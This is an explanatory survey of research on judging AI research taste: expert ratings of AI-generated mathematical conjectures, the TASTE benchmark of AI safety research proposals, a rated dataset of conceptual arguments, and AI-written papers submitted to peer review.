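The share solved doesn't fall steadily as importance rises, though the two most important groups are tiny. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) proposes a numerical score for non-triviality, but somebody still has to decide whether it measures what mathematicians care about. Of the three conditions, only whether a conjecture is interesting has to be judged by taste, or by waiting years to see who takes it up.

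### Expert ratings of AI conjectures

Few studies have asked experts to rate conjectures from language models, and their samples are small. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, gave two AI agents the same 30 papers and asked each for one new conjecture per paper. One agent had to map how theorems in the related literature build on one another, while the other could work as it liked. A collaborating mathematician who had written 12 of the papers compared the two conjectures for each of those 12, without knowing which agent had produced which, and preferred the mapping agent's conjecture eight times and the other's four times. Twelve fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 39% of the time.

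The majority vote of three AI judges agreed with the mathematician on 9 of the 12 pairs, a kappa of 0.47. Across all 30 papers, the judges found the mapping agent's conjectures more significant, ambitious and insightful, but the other agent's more plausible. So the overall winner depends on how much a grader values a bold conjecture that may be false. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preference rather than eventual mathematical value.

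In *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (LaHue, Burr and colleagues, 2026), one expert scored 15 AI-generated conjectures from 0 to 1. The intraclass correlation between the expert's scores and an AI judge's was 0.54 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.77), and the AI judge scored 0.16 higher on average. The rubric compared each conjecture with a theorem from a published paper. It allowed for variants and generalizations, but relevance to that theorem was one of the criteria, so an interesting conjecture about something else could lose marks.

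Neither study had a second expert grade the same conjectures, so the coefficients measure how well AI judges matched one mathematician. How far mathematicians would agree with one another remains unknown. Chen and Jiang's system wrote 665 problems in differential geometry (*Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, 2026). They conclude from "human verification" that many are new and valuable, but they don't report how many people checked the problems or how often the checkers agreed. They concede that the problems are "not so exciting" and include nothing like the Poincaré conjecture.

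In a larger study, *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online to rate how interesting contest problems were, from 0 to 100. Contest problems are easier to rate than conjectures. When the researchers split the raters into random halves, the squared correlation between the halves' average ratings was 0.72. Averages over many people agree more closely than individual ratings do. If each half had about 16 raters per problem, the Spearman-Brown formula implies a reliability of only about 0.26 for one person, similar to a conference reviewer's.

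AI judges matched the average human rating of these human-written problems fairly well, with squared correlations from 0.48 to 0.78. On AI-written problems, the best judge reached only about 0.11. An AI judge that does well on human-written problems may therefore be a poor filter for AI-written ones.

### Replacing opinion with a test

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECA*, graded 100 AI conjectures by giving them to an automated prover for up to five hours each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. They attributed 44 of the unresolved cases to technical difficulty and the other ten to faults such as missing assumptions or ambiguous wording. This is a useful test of whether a conjecture is precise and hard, but it can't show that a conjecture is interesting, since a prover may also fail on a tedious calculation.

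*COMPOSE* (Busbib and Werman, 2026) checks whether AI-generated claims match later papers, as *IdeaTaste* did for research proposals. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) combines formal checks in Lean with the system's own ten-point scores for novelty and potential significance.

### How far mathematicians share a taste

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, looked for evidence of mathematicians' taste in how they single out theorems in Mathlib, Lean's library. Contributors mark some theorems as main results, curators put some on lists, and some have names. Gangloff fitted a model to each of these choices, using features such as statement length and proof depth. Within a subfield, the model for main results ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one in 78% of pairs.

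One common set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the models' advantage over chance, and giving each subfield its own weights did not help. Individual authors had small but stable preferences. These results suggest that taste is largely shared. But the theorems that contributors marked, listed or named barely overlapped, so people can value similar qualities and still choose different theorems.

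Counting how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions. For definitions, however, later use was the best predictor, though a definition's form gave little indication of how much it would be used. Later use may therefore be more informative for some kinds of mathematical work than for others.

A conjecture is harder to assess this way than a theorem because there is no proof to examine. Gangloff's model used only features of the statement to predict which results researchers would put in their papers' introductions. It was right in about 53% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The features also did not reliably distinguish real theorems from close variants written by a language model, such as special cases and weaker versions. Someone judging an AI system's conjectures often has to choose between such close variants.

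## Ranking AI safety research proposals in the TASTE benchmark

TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) tests whether AI models can tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Baig and colleagues at Anthropic published it in August 2026. The proposals are about AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Much of this research concerns future systems, so there is no answer key for which proposals are good, and the gold labels have to come from researchers' opinions. At first, researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, and much of the work went into finding judgments that other researchers would share.

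### How an AI wrote the proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 human proposals for Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which one or two researchers spend four months on a project. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have led to each proposal. One question is what research would help with defenses that score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total.

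The model wrote 80 short proposals for each question. It picked the best of every four, leaving 20, and rated how closely each resembled the human proposals, as a rough measure of quality. An AI agent then chose three per question, with human feedback on their variety. Opus 4.6 polished the resulting 135 proposals.

Baig and colleagues thought selecting for resemblance to human work made the proposals better but less novel. The selection also removed many proposals that Opus 4.6 could recognize as weak. The remaining proposals may differ mainly in ways the model had missed, which would make the test harder for it and similar models. Opus 4.6 later scored 45% on the benchmark, where guessing would give 50%.

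### Rating, discussion and revision

Ten safety researchers from the MATS fellowship program and the Constellation research center rated the proposals. They had six months to four years of experience, and four of them rated the three proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), and scored its research direction and approach separately. They also stated weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. In the rubric, they were encouraged to mark proposals as equal when they had no clear preference, and told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. Only 150 of the 1,071 overall scores were 4 or 5.

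The four researchers then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each revised their own scores without having to reach a consensus. Reading and discussing each proposal took about ten minutes in total.

This procedure derives from older methods for collecting expert opinion. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War, experts answer questions separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Because they don't meet, a senior or persuasive expert is less able to dominate.

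The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation between experts. They first study the question and give private estimates. They then see one another's estimates and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and make sure everyone understands the question the same way. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the coordinator combines these, usually by averaging.

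Baig and colleagues describe their procedure as similar to IDEA. Researchers still judge separately first and then revise, but their final judgments are not averaged, so each gold label is one researcher's revised opinion. The researchers also work in pairs, so each hears only one other view.

Two people who have just talked may agree because one persuaded the other. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not joined that discussion and so served as held-out graders.

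### What raised agreement

The table shows how often researchers' preferences matched those of the other pair; guessing would match 50% of the time. A preference means a difference of at least one point between two overall scores. The last two columns compare proposals written for different questions, using a sampling method described below.

| Stated confidence | Stage | Same question | Same question, gap of 2 or more | Different questions | Different questions, gap of 2 or more |
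|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Before discussion | 56% | 53% | 49% | 48% |
| Weak | After discussion | 46% | 52% | 49% | 48% |
| Medium | Before discussion | 49% | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| Medium | After discussion | 42% | 45% | 51% | 56% |
| Strong | Before discussion | 59% | 46% | 54% | 59% |
| Strong | After discussion | 68% | 83% | 64% | 79% |

Across all judgments of proposals on the same question, agreement between the two pairs was 53% before discussion and 49% after it, so discussion alone did not bring the pairs closer. Pier and colleagues similarly found that panel discussion did not make different panels of grant reviewers agree. Baig and colleagues report a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but the 68% covers only strongly confident judgments after discussion.

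Discussion may still have improved the confidence ratings. A researcher who learned of a misreading could correct the score or become less confident, so a "strong" rating would be more reliable after discussion than before. Averaging the two partners' first-round scores did not have the same effect. When applied to the strongly confident judgments, averaging gave 57% agreement, compared with 59% without it.

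However, the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons and the 83% from only 18. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 and matched the other pair in 62% of them, compared with 59% for all of that researcher's first-round judgments. Agreement also rose for the other six researchers who had strongly confident judgments after discussion, but they had only two to eight comparisons each.

### Why the researchers disagreed

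Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 summarize 129 disagreements and assign each a main cause. Because an AI model assigned the causes, each cause's share of the disagreements is approximate.

| Main cause | Share | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% | Shared evidence in some cases, an experiment in others |
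| Different weighting of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Neither discussion nor more evidence |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Discussion |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | Discussion |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing, and sometimes discussion |
| Uncertainty about how well a proposal answers the question | 5% | A clear rule that the graders follow |
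| Other | 19% | Depends on the case |

Discussion can directly correct misreadings and fill gaps in knowledge, which account for 26% of the disagreements. Better writing and clearer rules could deal with another 11%. Agreement between pairs did not rise accordingly, perhaps because partners also persuaded each other of views that the other pair didn't share.

Differences in expectations are harder to resolve, because two researchers can share everything they know about a technique and still make different predictions. The Stanford study of research ideas found that carrying out the work can reveal problems that reviewers of the proposal missed. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals closer to their own specialty, which could reduce errors about what is already known.

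In one discussion about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether successful attacks leave detectable traces, considering it a simple, foundational first step. The researcher's partner found it unoriginal and preferred another proposal, citing earlier research that suggested it was promising. After hearing this, the first researcher gave the two proposals equal scores but still ranked the simple one slightly ahead. The partner kept the opposite order, and they still disagreed about how much originality mattered.

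### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that the same researcher had rated with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart overall. That researcher's preference became the gold label. The team found 166 such pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Both proposals answer the same question in 18 of these pairs and different questions in the other 74.

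Comparing proposals across questions gave the team many more pairs but made the labels harder to check, because often no held-out researcher had rated both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score at random for each proposal from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Suppose the gold label is that proposal A is better than proposal B, and the held-out researchers gave A scores of 4 and 3 and B scores of 4 and 2. The four possible draws are 4 against 4, 4 against 2, 3 against 4, and 3 against 2. Excluding the tie, two of the three remaining draws agree with the label.

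This method gives 77% agreement over 85 of the 92 pairs. The other seven produced only ties. Baig and colleagues use this figure as their estimate of expert performance, though they think it is slightly low because people use the five-point scale differently. A more common measure, which includes only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, gives 83% agreement but covers just 50 pairs.

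Other choices also affect the estimate of expert agreement. When Baig and colleagues simulated removing excess pairs at random, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. Four proposals still appear ten times each, and without them the benchmark has 52 pairs and agreement of about 70%. The team also left out answers to 24 other questions, partly because agreement on them was much lower. It had generated the proposals in those questions differently and had only four of the researchers answer them, but leaving out data because of low agreement makes the remaining labels look more reliable.

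One of the ten researchers supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, while four supplied none. A larger group of researchers checked the labels, but a model could still get a high score by predicting just those two people's opinions well.

### How well the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models at their highest available reasoning settings. Each model saw the rubric and two proposals, then estimated the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first higher.

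| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 (all three versions) | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% |

The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the order of the models means little. Fable 5's score corresponds to about 55 of the 92 pairs. A single model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time, but the best of 19 models guessing independently would do so about half the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more computation, which is some further evidence that it can do the task. It improved by a similar amount when it had to score one proposal at a time.

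The wording of the task affects results about as much as the choice of model. When Baig and colleagues asked Opus 5 for its own opinion instead of a prediction of the researcher's, its score rose from 51% to 62%. That put it level with Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and ahead of Fable 5, which stayed at 60%. Kimi K3 reached 66% when it also saw examples of the researchers' ratings. However, the models' explanations suggest that they often learned simple habits from these examples, like which techniques a certain researcher liked, rather than how to recognize good research.

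The models also seem to weigh criteria differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' answers about importance closely matched their overall choices but were only weakly related to the researchers' labels. Their answers about novelty predicted the researchers' labels better but had little connection with their overall choices. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore come from weighing the criteria differently, which also caused many of the disagreements among the researchers.

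### The effects of order and the visible question

Swapping the order of two proposals shifted Fable 5's probabilities by an average of 4 percentage points and Qwen3.7-Max's by 25. TASTE averages the two orders, so a model that always favors the first proposal scores 50%. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering, counts an answer as correct only if the model is right in both orders. Under that rule, a model that always favors the first option would score zero, and one that guessed independently each time would score 25%. Scores from the two benchmarks are not comparable because of this difference.

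Models did worst when comparing proposals that answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs from the same question when it could see the question. Held-out researchers agreed with 82% of the labels on same-question pairs.

The models' explanations suggest that they misjudged same-question pairs because they considered how well the proposals answered the question, a criterion the rubric excluded. This was the main concern in 42% of explanations for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models on same-question pairs by 17 points, though with 18 pairs this is only about three more correct answers per model. Answering the question is a reasonable criterion in many settings, so this result shows a failure to follow the rubric more than an inability to judge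 research.

### Whether the comparison with experts is fair

A reader of the announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers could discuss the proposals while the models could not. Researchers had clearly beaten chance only after discussion and when strongly confident. Baig and colleagues confirmed both points and suggested the more exact conclusion that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. They defended testing single models by arguing that a capable reasoning model should use extra computation better than a simulated conversation would. That is plausible for Fable 5, but most of the other models did not improve with more computation, and Baig and colleagues did not test models that discuss proposals with each other.

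Another reader thought that neither a researcher spending ten minutes per proposal nor a model giving a short answer without web search could form a considered opinion. Search might help with the 9% of disagreements that arose because one researcher didn't know earlier work. It would also bring the test closer to how a research group chooses projects.

No TASTE scores for newer models appear to be public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released four days after the benchmark, doesn't include TASTE among its tests. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts at choosing experiments. Those experiments had measurable results, so it is unclear whether the model would also do well on TASTE.

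### What the filtering leaves out

Pairs with high confidence and a large score gap have a winner that is obvious to at least one researcher. The three proposals for each of the 45 questions form 135 same-question pairs, but the benchmark includes only 18 of them. TASTE therefore measures agreement with experts mainly where experts already tend to agree. A model that matched experts on these pairs could still be useless for choosing between two good proposals, a decision research programs often face.

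Some filtering is unavoidable, because a benchmark can't reward a model for predicting judgments that are effectively random. Baig and colleagues ran into this problem when they had researchers compare AI proposals with reworded human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, but the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result can't show that the AI proposals were as good as the human ones.

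The team had also entered two AI proposals in a real selection meeting for the Fellows Program in December 2025. It picked the two it thought best from 40 that a different AI setup had produced, and edited them lightly. The selectors didn't know an AI was involved and ranked one proposal 37th of 74 and the other last. Two proposals are too few to show much about AI systems in general, but the gap between their ranks suggests that the team's choice was a poor guide to the selectors' opinions.

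### What a perfect judge could score

The 77% estimate is not the highest possible score, since a judge better than the experts could beat it. Baig and colleagues don't calculate a maximum, but their figure allows a rough estimate under some assumptions. One proposal in every pair is truly better. The researcher who supplied the label and the held-out researcher each recognize it with the same probability a, every pair is equally hard, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

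a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

This gives a = (1 + √0.54) / 2, or about 0.87. A judge who always chose the better proposal would score about 87%, because the other 13% of the labels would be wrong. On the same assumptions, Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it chose the better proposal about 64% of the time.

The estimate changes if the assumptions do:

- **Equal accuracy:** The labels come from strongly confident researchers, while the held-out researchers could have any level of confidence. If held-out researchers were right 80% of the time, the labels would have to be right 95% of the time to produce 77% agreement, and a perfect judge would score 95%.
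- **Equal difficulty:** If researchers were always right on 54% of pairs and guessed on the rest, they would still agree 77% of the time, but a perfect judge would score only 77%.
- **Independent mistakes:** If the same features misled both researchers, the labels would be less accurate than 87%, and a perfect judge would score lower.

The 77% is itself uncertain. Under the original assumptions, the 70% agreement found when excluding the four most frequent proposals implies a maximum of about 82%, and the 83% from the more common measure implies a maximum of about 91%.

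It may also be wrong to assume that one proposal is truly better, since about a fifth of the disagreements came from different priorities. The 87% figure can still have a meaning. If 87% of researchers preferred the same proposal in every pair, two random researchers would agree 77% of the time, and a model that always sided with the majority would score 87%. The score alone doesn't show whether a model recognizes better research or predicts what most safety researchers like. A model could also score above 87% by learning the preferences of the two researchers who supplied most of the labels.

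## Rating arguments on questions with no accessible answer

Somebody could test a TASTE proposal by doing the research, but no experiment will show whether people have free will, or whether utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much well-being they produce, is the best moral theory. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if nobody can realistically obtain a ground truth or point to a widely accepted method for settling it, but people can make progress by debating arguments. Some subjects, such as voting theory, include both kinds of question. Whether a set of voting axioms is consistent is a mathematical question, while which properties a voting rule should have is a conceptual one.

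The central thesis is that people can agree on how good an argument is without agreeing on the conclusion, especially when they see the argument in context. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it breaks down when amounts of well-being are infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that the objection is sensible but less central than the complaint that utilitarianism sometimes recommends acts that seem wrong. They can also agree that Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant if Alice defended the theory only for finite cases.

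The dataset therefore pairs 442 positions with 951 critiques, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The team chose some of these because its best AI judges disagreed about them, which makes the dataset harder for similar models.

### The rubric and the is-ought example

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria. One position in the dataset tries to bridge the "is-ought gap", the idea that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. It argues:

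1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another is that premise 2 is a moral claim in disguise. The table gives the scores from Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen, in that order.

| Criterion | What it measures | Critique of premise 1 | Critique of premise 2 |
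|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 0.90, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
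| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The critique of premise 1 fails because the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can still accept that she believes in one. Premise 2, by contrast, implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, missed this distinction and gave the critique of premise 1 an overall score of 0.9.

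A defender of the argument could still insist that premise 2 only describes a set of beliefs. In giving full marks for strength, the raters also adopted the same position on what counts as a factual statement.

### Why strength and centrality count only as a product

A critique's strength multiplied by its centrality measures the fraction of confidence it should remove from a reader who previously found the position convincing. Suppose the position is that X and Y are independent, each is 50% likely, and either would be enough to make Z true. The probability of Z is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Disproving X would lower it to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6, which matches the fall in the probability of Z from 75% to 62.5%.

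Raters usually agree more easily on the product of centrality and strength than on the two separate scores, because critics rarely state exactly which claim they are attacking. Suppose a critic shows that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a criterion that the critic wrongly considers essential. One rater may think the critic is attacking the claim that approval voting is a good system. That claim is central but hardly damaged, so the rater gives 1 for centrality and 0.2 for strength. A second rater may think the critic is attacking the claim that approval voting meets the criterion. The critic has refuted that claim, but it matters little, so the second rater gives 0.2 for centrality and 1 for strength, which results in the same product of 0.2.

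Cooper and Lukas Finnveden disagreed about the centrality and strength of a real critique of approval voting but nearly agreed on the product of the two. Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Their products were 0.34 and 0.32, and both gave an overall score of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't try to resolve disagreements about either criterion alone, and they score models only on the product.

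### How far the raters agreed

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues take a weighted average of the absolute differences between them:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term stands for the difference between the two raters' scores on that item, so identical ratings give a loss of 0. If the human rater scored the critique below 0.5 for clarity, only clarity and the overall score count toward the loss. The table shows how far three colleagues' ratings were from Cooper's first ratings, with OpenAI's GPT-5 for comparison.

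| Rater | Critiques also rated by Cooper | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss on the same critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

In another test, four people independently rated 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues compared everyone's ratings with the average of the final ones. The raters' average losses ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169.

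The figures after discussion overstate agreement, because each rater's scores are part of the average and the raters had all talked to one another. TASTE used held-out graders for this reason, but this test had none. The initial ratings are better evidence, and they were already closer to the group's final view than GPT-5's ratings were.

Cooper had also rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, without seeing other people's. This reduced her loss from 0.123 to 0.077, which suggests that much of the original gap came from slips or inconsistency. She had made many of the first ratings under earlier versions of the rubric. AI judges' ratings were available during the recheck, but she thought rereading helped more than they did.

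Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion reduced nearly all of them to 0.3 or less, but three remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique addressed the position that poverty doesn't reduce freedom because only interference by other people can. It compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Its point was that it seems odd to call only the second person unfree. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The four disagreed about how intuitively compelling the comparison was.

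The last case concerned a proposal that the state enforce ethnic mixing in every neighborhood. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The rubric gives little credit for a point that anyone holding the position would already have considered, and the raters disagreed about whether this was such a point.

These results give the central thesis partial support. Raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. But Cooper and colleagues report no ratings of the conclusions themselves, so the test can't show how much easier it is to agree on arguments than on conclusions. Raters also can't always judge an argument separately from its conclusion. If a position rests entirely on the claim that God exists and a critique denies that claim, the rater has to take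 a view on whether God exists to score the critique.

### One person's judgment as the standard

Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, covering all but five of the critiques. Oesterheld supplied 211, Kastner 130, Nguyen 103, Lukas Gloor 43 and Finnveden 25. A model that scores well on the dataset has therefore mainly reproduced Cooper's judgment.

Using one main rater makes the ratings more consistent. If Cooper rated one critique of a position and a more lenient colleague rated another, the second could score higher only because its rater was more lenient. Her standard is also unusually well documented, because the rubric is long and detailed and her colleagues' ratings show roughly how much hers differ from theirs. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the dataset keeps the ratings from before and after each discussion, with explanations. A single rating can take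 more than 30 minutes, so getting a second one for every critique would have made the dataset much smaller.

However, the labels also reflect Cooper's personal tendencies. In the case about freedom, a model would lose points for agreeing with the other three raters instead of her. Adding more critiques would not fix this, because a stable tendency would affect her ratings of all of them. The colleagues are not an independent check either, since they work on the same project. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best AI judges. This can correct real mistakes but tends to favor the models, as does rechecking an answer key only where a system disagrees with it.

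Writing style is another problem. The raters could not see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when a language model had. Model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while the team's own long critiques almost always received high scores. Raters may have favored their own team's writing, and a model could do well by recognizing the style without following the argument.

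*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides some evidence about how models rate critiques. It reports training Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, to predict the expert ratings. Before training, the model gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the worst model-written critiques and 10% of the worst human-written ones. After training, it gave no critique in either group such a high score. The trained model kept its advantage when the critiques were reworded, so it had not simply memorized phrases. But rewording leaves other cues in place, such as how many points a critique makes, and the experiment could not show whether style had influenced Cooper.

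Other researchers already use the dataset as a standard. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) used it as one test of whether making models risk-averse had side effects on their reasoning.

### Ranking errors and the 2025 models

Cooper and colleagues base their main ranking of models on pairs of critiques of the same position. A model loses nothing if it puts a pair in the same order as the human rater. It loses the difference between the two human scores if it reverses the order, and half that difference if it scores the two critiques equally. Suppose the human gives critiques A, B and C overall scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7. The model loses nothing on A and B, 0.5 for reversing A and C, and 0.1 for reversing B and C.

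| Pair | Difference in human scores | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | Right | 0 |
| A and C | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.1 | Wrong | 0.1 |

The weighted pairwise ranking error for this position is (0 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.20, and a model's final figure is the average over all positions. The weighting makes sense because a difference of 0.1 between human ratings may be little more than noise. The error also doesn't depend on whether a model's ratings are high or low overall.

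The team dated its paper September 2025 and posted it in July 2026, so the models it tested are old. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080 against Cooper's ratings, compared with 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.173 for random guessing. Random guessing gets half of the total weight wrong, so GPT-5's error is equivalent to getting about 23% of it wrong. Newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones from the same company.

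Extra reasoning made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. The largest change was 0.015, less than the margin of error for either model. Their best guess was that companies had trained this mode mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill did not carry over. However, the prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without the mode wrote out some reasoning. The comparison therefore shows that the special training added little, but not whether reasoning itself helps.

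### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026 the dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. ACCoRD, worth 20%, checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever considers "A and B" more likely than A alone. This test doesn't need expert opinion as a standard, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong. The other 20% is DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory.

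Cooper still rated all but 16 of the critiques. Epoch AI describes the new LMCA score as 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' ratings. With fewer than 1.5 ratings per critique, that average is often just Cooper's score.

Because human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would score about 85 on LMCA. The ceiling for the whole index is then 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. If the noise is random, a correlation of 0.85 with an ideal judge implies that the ratings have a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72. That is far above the 0.3 or so for a single conference reviewer, but the dataset contains many hopeless critiques, which make high reliability easier to achieve.

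Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score in August, 73.6. Claude Fable 5 scored lower, although it beat Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks. Leading models' scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027.

The index can't show whether extra reasoning still makes little difference, because every model ran at its maximum effort. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compares, on a small scale, rating an argument immediately with reasoning in writing first. Reasoning first cut Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error by 23%, from 0.065 to 0.050, and Qwen 3.6-27B's by 8%, from 0.108 to 0.100. Written reasoning therefore seems to help at least one strong 2026 model judge arguments. This doesn't contradict the 2025 result, which compared two kinds of written reasoning. Nobody appears to have repeated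 that comparison on newer models.

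## AI-written papers graded by blind reviewers and by the original authors

AI systems can now produce whole research papers, from the idea through the experiments to the final text. Some developers have tested such papers by submitting them to conferences, where reviewers don't know which papers an AI wrote. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and had the original authors grade the results. Conference reviewers passed some AI papers, while the original authors rejected both AI papers they graded. These outcomes are hard to compare because the developers chose which papers the conference reviewers saw.

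### Two papers that passed blind review

The AI Scientist-v2, built by the company Sakana AI and its partners, forms a hypothesis, runs experiments and writes a paper about them. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* describes how the company submitted three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two papers fell below it.

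According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, the reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. The organizers confirmed that they would probably have accepted the successful paper. The team withdrew it before publication, as planned, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-written papers belong in the same venues as human-written ones.

The workshop had 43 submissions (R&D World, 2025), and the paper ranked in about the top 45%. That was enough for acceptance because workshops typically accept 60% to 70% of submissions, compared with 20% to 30% at main conferences (The Decoder). Sakana AI thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main ICLR conference.

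One success in three is weak evidence about the system. Exactly one of three papers would be accepted 24% of the time whether each had a 65% chance of acceptance or only a 10% chance.

Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* announced that the startup's system, Zochi, had a paper accepted for the main proceedings of ACL, a leading natural language processing conference and a more selective venue. ACL (2025) accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for the main conference, or about 20%. Intology reported that its paper's final score put it in the top 8.2%.

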